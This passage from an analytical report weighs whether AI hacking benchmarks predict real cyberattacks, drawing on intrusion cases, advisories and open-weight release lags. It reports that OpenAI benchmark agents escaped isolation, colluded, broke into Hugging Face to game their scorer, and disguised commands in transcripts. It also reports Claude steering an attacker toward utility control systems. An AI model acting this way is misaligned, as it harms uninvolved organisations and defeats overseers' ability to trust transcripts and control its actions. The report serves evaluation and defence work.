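The attacker had asked Claude to survey the office network and had shown no previous interest in industrial equipment. Claude found a server that connected the office to the utility's control systems, identified it as a valuable target, and tried to log in. It failed, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the control systems.

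The evidence of what the AI did is firm because investigators had the attacker's own files. It shows that a model can draw a general-purpose hacker's attention to industrial equipment, but not that a model can operate or damage that equipment. Dragos concludes that the AI contributed no new industrial attack methods. In Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial range, an early version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office part of the network, whereas in Monterrey a person working with weaker models got through a real office network but didn't get past the boundary with the industrial one.

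NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), a broader warning published in August 2026, reports that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run equipment such as pumps and valves. The attackers looked for poorly protected controllers that were exposed to the internet. The five American agencies judged that the attackers were probably gathering information and preparing to cause disruption later. The advisory doesn't name the attackers or describe any disruption caused by the scripts. Smart Industry's *U.S. agencies report cybercriminals used AI-generated code to crack Siemens PLCs* reports that Siemens, which makes the controllers, told the trade magazine that the advisory described no new vulnerabilities.

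The advisory appeared during a series of attacks on water systems. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that attackers targeted the industrial equipment of more than 30 water systems in Minnesota in late July. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in some American towns, attackers changed the water pressure and officials advised people to boil their water. It also cites a report in The Telegraph that Iranian-backed hackers had caused a British power plant to shut down for four days, without affecting the wider electricity supply. *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) reports that Iran was suspected of involvement in the American attacks, but that this had not been established.

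Even together, these reports don't establish that AI helped shut down a power plant or disrupt water supplies. A connection to the water attacks is plausible, because Sabin reports that the AI-generated scripts target a type of device that played a key role in them. For the British plant, it wasn't public at the time of Sabin's article which devices the hackers had reached.

In one of Anthropic's cases, ShinyHunters affiliates who had broken into an energy company claimed they could remotely control the current in electric car chargers at customers' homes. Anthropic reports this only as a claim, and criminals demanding money have a reason to exaggerate.

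The record on industrial systems consists of one well-documented attempt that failed, an official warning about preparations, and some disruptive attacks in which the role of AI is unknown. That is too little to test whether scores on an industrial range predict anything. But it suggests that the hardest ranges may test for more skill than some attackers need. An attacker doesn't need a model that can finish Cooling Tower to get into a controller that is connected to the internet and still has its default password. For targets like these, the number of attacks may depend mainly on who wants to cause disruption and how many exposed devices they can find.

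### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking the ExploitGym benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

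Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because not every flaw in ExploitGym allows the kind of attack the benchmark asks for. They started looking for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the secret strings that prove success, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI hadn't switched on the check the agents were worried about.

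This incident is strong evidence that test skills transfer to real systems, because the agents reached the live systems of a technology company that had no part in the test. One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed only 28% of its runs on CyScenarioBench and never solved Zero Energy. An unreleased OpenAI model also took part, so Sol's scores describe only some of the agents.

The number of agents may have mattered even more. If one agent had a 0.5% chance of finding a way into a system, the chance that at least one of 700 independent agents would succeed is 97% (1 − 0.995^700). These agents weren't independent, though. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. A range that tests one agent at a time can't measure the effect of this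 cooperation.

The intrusion and AISI's testing incident that month were accidents rather than misuse, so neither shows how often people with harmful intentions will use a capable model.

The investigation had limits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators state that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and analysed most of them using AI agents that were often unreliable. They also didn't try to confirm OpenAI's separate account of the incident. Siddik treats companies' own accounts of such incidents as preliminary until they are independently corroborated, and the METR report corroborates the agents' behaviour but not everything that happened.

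In about 7% of the transcripts checked, agents successfully disguised some of the commands they ran. All the examples were small, but they should worry testers, who rely on transcripts to work out whether a model earned its score.

### Counting software flaws

If AI makes it easier to find flaws, more flaws should appear in public databases. That wouldn't necessarily mean more attacks, because attackers may exploit only a small share of the recorded flaws.

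The number of exploited flaws can still rise when the share exploited stays small and steady, though. If attackers exploit 1% of the flaws recorded each year, and the number recorded rises from 50,000 to 100,000, the number exploited doubles from 500 to 1,000. Even this increase wouldn't measure harm from AI, because we can't tell from the count whether the attackers used AI or how much damage they did. Exploiting one flaw in a widely used product can do more harm than exploiting a hundred in obscure ones.

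An increase in recorded flaws can also be good news, because defenders find many of them and a flaw has to be found before anyone can fix it. Epoch AI counted the high-severity and critical flaws recorded for 21 notable organisations around the time that Project Glasswing gave its members Mythos Preview. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May.

It is tempting to credit the new model with the whole increase, but Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models. Roughly speaking,

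flaws found = money spent searching × flaws found per dollar

A rise of 262% means the organisations recorded 3.6 times as many flaws as before. If their spending on the search stayed the same, they also found 3.6 times as many per dollar, but if it tripled, they found only 1.2 times as many per dollar. Epoch AI doesn't have the spending figures needed to calculate the actual change, and delays between finding a flaw and recording it make the monthly numbers even harder to interpret.

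Results from a single project, curl, might help compare Mythos Preview with earlier AI tools. Curl is a widely used program for transferring data, and its code is among the most heavily checked in the world. Its maintainers had reportedly used several AI tools to look for flaws. Mythos Preview then found one more, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

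This result is evidence against the idea that Mythos Preview can find serious flaws everywhere, but it is weak evidence about how the model compares with older ones. If earlier tools had already found nearly all the flaws, even a much better model would have found few more. A fairer test would give an old model and a new one the same budget and the same unchecked code.

Organisations with less thoroughly checked software were more impressed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered the model as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, estimated that the latest models did a year's worth of security testing in less than three weeks. Both companies were partners in Glasswing, and neither statement separates the model's skill from the effort that went into using it. Epoch AI thinks the clearest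 improvement is that the model raises fewer false alarms. That could make a large practical difference. Of the three methods in AISI's exercise, reading source code took the most staff time because staff had to sort through doubtful reports.

### Why attacks are hard to match with scores

Calculating a correlation between test scores and attacks would require a reasonably complete list of AI-assisted attacks. Which attacks are known depends heavily on who can observe them. Anthropic can see what people do with Claude on its own service, but nobody can monitor an open-weight model on a criminal's private computer in the same way. If criminals move from Claude to open-weight models, the number of known cases could fall while misuse increases.

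Better detection can make AI-assisted attacks seem more common when their number hasn't changed. Suppose there are 1,000 such attacks in each of two years, and investigators recognise the AI's role in 5% of them in the first year and 10% in the second. Known cases would double from 50 to 100. If test scores also rose in the second year, they would seem to have predicted an increase in attacks, when only detection had improved.

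It is also becoming harder to tell who carried out an attack. CSIS points out that investigators recognise groups partly by their habits in writing code and messages, and that these clues disappear when AI does the writing. Anthropic says a sophisticated attack is no longer a reliable sign of a government, since individuals now manage operations that used to need a skilled team. Some attackers also run Claude on access keys stolen from its customers, so the activity appears to come from the customer. Knowing who is responsible matters for prediction because a rise in attacks by governments would have different causes from a rise in attacks by amateurs, and only the latter would suggest that models were replacing skills the attackers lacked.

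Much of the detailed evidence comes from companies reporting on their own products. Anthropic, for example, decides which cases to publish and how to describe them, and outsiders can't examine the accounts it has banned. Publishing a dramatic case is embarrassing, but it also advertises how capable the model is and how closely the company watches for misuse. The evidence on the Monterrey intrusion is more convincing than most because two outside firms, Gambit Security and Dragos, analysed material from the attack itself. Dragos does have a commercial interest, since it sells the kind of industrial monitoring it recommends.

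Defences also change in response to the same models. Suppose a new model would have raised the number of successful attacks from 100 to 200 a year, but defenders used it to fix enough flaws to prevent 60% of those 200. Successful attacks would fall to 80 a year, even though the model would have doubled them without the repairs. Records of failed attempts would help to reveal the increase in what attackers could do, because an attack blocked by a recent repair is still evidence of the attacker's and the model's abilities. But targets have little reason to publish such records, and often don't know that anyone tried.

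## Have the tests given early warning?

A test may give useful warning that attackers will soon be able to do something new, even if it can't forecast the number of attacks. For this to work, current models have to score below the maximum, so that the next improvement shows up in the score. The warning also has to come early enough for defenders to prepare, and somebody has to be ready to act on it. If the test misses real dangers or raises too many false alarms, people will stop paying attention.

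### How testers calculate a time horizon

To calculate a model's cyber time horizon, AISI first determines how long each task in its suite of short challenges would take a human expert. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then records how often the model succeeds on each task and finds the task length at which the success rate falls to 80%.

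Testers can do this by fitting a curve such as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β controls how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 80% gives t = h × 0.25^(1/β). A model that succeeds half the time on two-hour tasks has an 80% time horizon of 30 minutes if β is 1, and an hour if β is 2. A time horizon therefore means little unless the tester also gives the success rate.

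AISI measures progress by fitting an exponential curve to the time horizons of the best models at each date. A time horizon that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) per year.

### Progress outran the trend

AISI estimated the doubling time at 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out, so it didn't depend on a single unusual result.

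Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, made a separate estimate using 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives the main results. The table also includes METR's work on software engineering, a related but broader skill. AISI calculated the doubling time for that work.

| Estimate | Models released | Success rate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
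|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | – | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus, longer period | Since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, recent models | Since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| METR, software tasks | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

The difference between a doubling time of 8 months and one of 4.7 months matters a lot for planning. Suppose the best models can do one-hour tasks and a government would be alarmed by a model that could do 16-hour tasks, four doublings away. The government would have 32 months to prepare under the November estimate, but only about 19 under the February estimate.

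Even the February estimate was soon too slow. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends that spring, and in May AISI couldn't tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. AISI had never offered the curve as a forecast, but anyone who used it as one would have correctly expected models to improve quickly while overestimating how long they would take to reach this level.

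A trend line can also give late warning if it is based on tests with a small token budget. In Lyptus's tests, GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% time horizon of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. At Lyptus's recent rate of progress, that increase of about 3.4 times would take ten months. An attacker willing to pay for five times as many tokens could therefore have an ability ten months before the two-million-token trend line reached it. AISI's time horizons depend on the token budget in much the same way.

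Both groups found that progress sped up, so the acceleration is unlikely to come from an oddity in one set of tasks. But they tested some of the same models with the same basic method, so their results could share its faults. For example, the time a task takes people is only a rough guide to how hard it is for a model.

### Six long tasks

The estimates are least reliable for the most capable models, because those estimates depend on AISI's six longest tasks, which take an expert 8 to 12 hours. AISI had few human timings for these tasks, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt.

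Perfect scores on six eight-to-twelve-hour tasks don't establish that a model is 80% reliable at that length. A model that always succeeded on 80% of all possible tasks of that length and always failed on the rest would have a 26% chance of solving all six in a random selection (0.8^6). Running each task again wouldn't reduce the uncertainty, because it comes from which tasks are in the suite.

The scores also don't show where the model would start to fail. If it succeeds on nearly all tasks of up to 12 hours, its true time horizon could be 15 hours or 100, and it's hard to tell which from a curve fitted to data with so few failures. AISI's margins of error for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 therefore extend very far upwards. The short tasks could still show that these models were better than earlier ones, but not reliably how much better, which was what governments most needed to know.

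### Which tests gave notice first?

The short tasks gave the earliest warning of a general rise in hacking ability. A model completed a short expert-level task in April 2025, a year before AISI reported that any model had finished a cyber range. By November 2025 the short tasks had also given a doubling time, which the two cyber ranges were too few to provide.

Ranges gave warning later, but of something closer to a real attack. They showed that a model could take over a small, weakly defended network on its own, and they could still distinguish between models that scored almost perfectly on short tasks. Giving partial credit revealed progress that counting only completions would have missed. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos Preview, never finished The Last Ones but got halfway through on average.

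Zero Energy gave no such notice, since two models solved it the first time AISI used it. This may be partly because a network without a planted path has no list of steps to count, so making the range more realistic also removed the score that had been the most useful early signal. Testers could recover some of that signal by recording which machines a model takes over, as Liu and colleagues do in AgentCyberRange.

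Ranges also take a long time to build. Zero Energy took five months, and AISI estimated in February that time horizons double every 4.7 months. If that rate holds, a range that takes five months to build and is meant to last another year must be solvable only by models with a time horizon about 12 times that of the best model when work begins (2^(17/4.7)). With a doubling time of 8 months, a little over four times would be enough. This calculation simplifies by treating a range as one long task, but it shows why a test that seems very hard when work on it begins may be easy by the time it is ready.

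Neither format gave much notice of the misuse that came first. Attackers used Claude in the 2025 espionage campaign months before any model finished a range. They could do this because people made the decisions that a model has to make alone in a test. Accidents present a similar problem. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. Tests that measure the limits of a model's skill will tend to miss dangers that require very little skill.

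### What developers did

The restricted release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 is the clearest case of a developer acting before a model became widely available. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, and AISI had tested it before deployment. Opus 4.6 already scored about 100% on the Cybench puzzles, so they can't have been the reason for treating Mythos Preview differently, and harder tests were needed to tell the two models apart.

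Developers also try to decide in advance how they will respond to test results by defining capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra precautions. A threshold reduces the temptation to reinterpret an awkward score when a release date is close. Constantin reports that OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra its "Critical" cyber rating when it launched the model in mid-November 2026.

The rating therefore didn't prevent the release, and OpenAI launched the model with safeguards. AISI ran its tests from 10 to 13 November but published the results on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch. OpenAI could have learned from the tests before the release, but the results came too late to warn anyone else about it. They were still early enough to warn about similar models from developers with weaker safeguards.

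Risk ratings, like test scores, can reach a maximum and stop reflecting further improvement in models. "Critical" is the top of OpenAI's scale, so a much more dangerous model would get the same label as one that had just reached that level.

### What governments told defenders

Official warnings multiplied from April 2026. AISI says the jumps in ability it saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 prompted international warnings. On 23 April, New Zealand's NCSC advised senior leaders in *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026) that attackers could use AI to find and exploit flaws faster and on a larger scale. In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said AI would transform cyber operations within months rather than years.

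Britain's NCSC responded to Zero Energy on the day AISI published the results. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* addresses all organisations, not only those that run critical services. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC advises organisations to disconnect anything that doesn't need to be on the internet and to fix flaws in the rest within hours rather than days. They should replace or remove old systems they can't repair or monitor, and until then assume that someone may already have broken in. The NCSC also thinks any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date.

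It considered it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that fall short of its basic standards, but said the test result didn't prove that AI could reliably defeat any well-secured organisation. It also expected such attacks to be detectable.

The NCSC acknowledges that little of its advice is new. A UK government open letter to business leaders similarly recommends Cyber Essentials, the government's certification scheme for basic security. The test result mainly made this advice more urgent. Taking unnecessary systems off the internet also makes a company safer from human attackers, so it is useful even if the warning about AI proves exaggerated.

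Some of the advice is also hard to follow. In a September article that Martin describes, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can. A failed attack may have no consequences for the attacker, but a bad repair can shut down the system it was meant to protect. Defence also lacks a clear signal of success, so a person has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it. If Chismon is right, a company that rushes every repair to meet a target of hours will sometimes cause the disruption it was trying to avoid, but working more slowly would leave it exposed for longer. Earlier notice from a test would help only if the company used the time to make rapid repairs safer.

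### What became of the American testing process?

*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump's order of 2 June, gave US federal agencies until 1 August to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. This process was to replace the government's largely improvised testing, to which leading AI companies were objecting, Axios reported in July 2026.

Under the voluntary process that the Federation of American Scientists describes in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet a classified threshold. The government then asks the developers of those models for up to 30 days to examine them before "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, get early access.

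The White House met the deadline, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The White House declined to publish the framework, which isn't classified, though its benchmarks and thresholds are. It also wouldn't say when companies would start using the framework, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

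By early September, federal agencies were facing a lawsuit. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reports that the campaign group Protect Democracy and others criticised how little the agencies had revealed. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, and it appears to have remained so. Later that month, the president and six AI companies signed a separate voluntary accord. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

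It makes sense to keep the test material secret, because a developer could train a model on published tasks. But that doesn't justify withholding the rules of the process. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments and that the government publish its criteria for choosing trusted partners.

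Secrecy also keeps outsiders from judging whether the process gives good warnings, because they can't count its misses and false alarms without knowing which models crossed the threshold. And if the government acts on a result only by briefing trusted partners, a small water company that isn't one of them will get no notice.

### How long until open-weight models catch up?

A developer can restrict a closed model, but attackers may soon be able to download an open-weight model that is just as good. The delay between the two releases gives defenders time to prepare. AISI estimates this delay by finding the closed model whose scores an open-weight model matches and comparing their release dates.

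In July 2026, AISI put the delay at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Lyptus independently estimated 5.7 months. AISI's figure depends on the kind of test:

| Open-weight model | Short tasks | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Matches Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Matches Claude Opus 4.5, nearly 7 months older |
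| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Matches Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Does worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

Both open-weight models were further behind on the range than on short tasks, so defenders who relied on short tasks alone would have expected whole attacks to become possible sooner. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges.

AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, about a week before Moonshot AI was due to release the weights. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, close to Opus 4.6's 16, which put it about five months behind that model. It also finished the range once, a few months after AISI had reported the first completion by any model. But it never managed to run its own code in ExploitBench, which Mythos Preview had already done, so on that skill it was more than three months behind and still hadn't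 caught up.

So open-weight models don't catch up on a single date. If they had followed Mythos Preview by 4 to 7 months in every skill, they would have matched it between August and November 2026. AISI had cautioned that it couldn't tell from its figures whether open-weight models would reproduce the spring's jumps at the same pace. The NCSC expects open-weight models to catch up during 2027 on the abilities seen in Zero Energy. A lag of 4 to 7 months after GPT-6.2 Astra's release would put that between mid-March and mid-June.

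Defenders may have less time to prepare than the full delay. They can learn of the new ability after the closed model's release, and their time ends early if attackers get past that model's safeguards. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them. With seven months' notice, a company that needs a year to replace its old systems would have to start before any model had demonstrated the ability, based on a trend.

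Nobody can withdraw a model's weights once they are public, and open-weight models are often cheap to run. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 on tasks that both solved every time. When the delay ends, people who couldn't previously afford the same ability may therefore gain it.

### Were the warnings false alarms?

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, but within weeks OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public. The two models looked about equally good at hacking in early tests, and no catastrophe followed the release. Sceptics can reasonably ask whether Anthropic and the governments raised a false alarm.

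Official observers haven't seen a surge in attacks either. In September 2026, Martin reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates since the Five Eyes warning, without a comparable rise in cyberattacks. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that by November experts still hadn't seen exploitation rise to match the increase in known flaws.

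The usual reply is that the warnings worked because GPT-5.5 had safeguards, and defenders used AI to find flaws that software makers fixed before attackers could use them. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that major technology providers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month. These figures are good evidence that AI has changed the search for flaws, which was part of the forecast, but only indirect evidence that the fixes prevented attacks, because attackers might never have used most of those flaws.

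The absence of attacks supports the sceptics, but only weakly at first, because a few quiet months would be likely even if the warnings were right. Suppose the alarm was equally likely to be justified or false, and that the chance of a major attack in any six months is 20% if it was justified, even with safeguards and repairs, and 5% if it was false. After six quiet months, the probability that the alarm was justified falls only from 50% to 46%. After two quiet years, it falls to 33%.

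The reply that precautions prevented the harm could become impossible to disprove. No outcome would count against the test if an attack confirmed its warning and the absence of one was credited to precautions. Researchers can avoid this by looking at places where the precautions were missing. If repairs prevented the harm, organisations that delayed them should suffer more AI-assisted break-ins than similar organisations that didn't. If safeguards prevented it, attacks should increase after an equally capable open-weight model comes out. If neither happens, the false-alarm explanation would become much more convincing.

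Testers could also measure safeguards more directly. According to Axios, Anthropic said it was working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others on a standard benchmark for jailbreaks, or ways of getting past a model's safeguards. The benchmark is meant to measure what an attacker could achieve with a jailbreak, not just whether one exists. The results would help show how much of the calm after GPT-5.5's release could be due to safeguards.

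The lack of a catastrophe is also a poor standard for judging the tests, because AISI's April results supported a claim only about small, weakly defended networks and never predicted a disaster at a power company. Some officials have since made bolder forecasts with dates. In November 2026, Horne warned of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents in the coming months, and the NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned that Britain faced AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. If incidents stay at their usual level through 2027, it will be fair to count the first forecast as wrong unless there is good evidence that precautions prevented the rise.

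The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what people do in response. Suppose a company can prevent a £1 million loss by spending £20,000 to take an old system off the internet. Disconnecting it is worthwhile if the chance of the loss is above 2%, so even an alarm that is usually false would be useful. Restricting a model has greater downsides, partly because defenders can't use it to find flaws in their own systems. A developer therefore needs stronger evidence to withhold a model for a year than a company needs to disconnect an old system.
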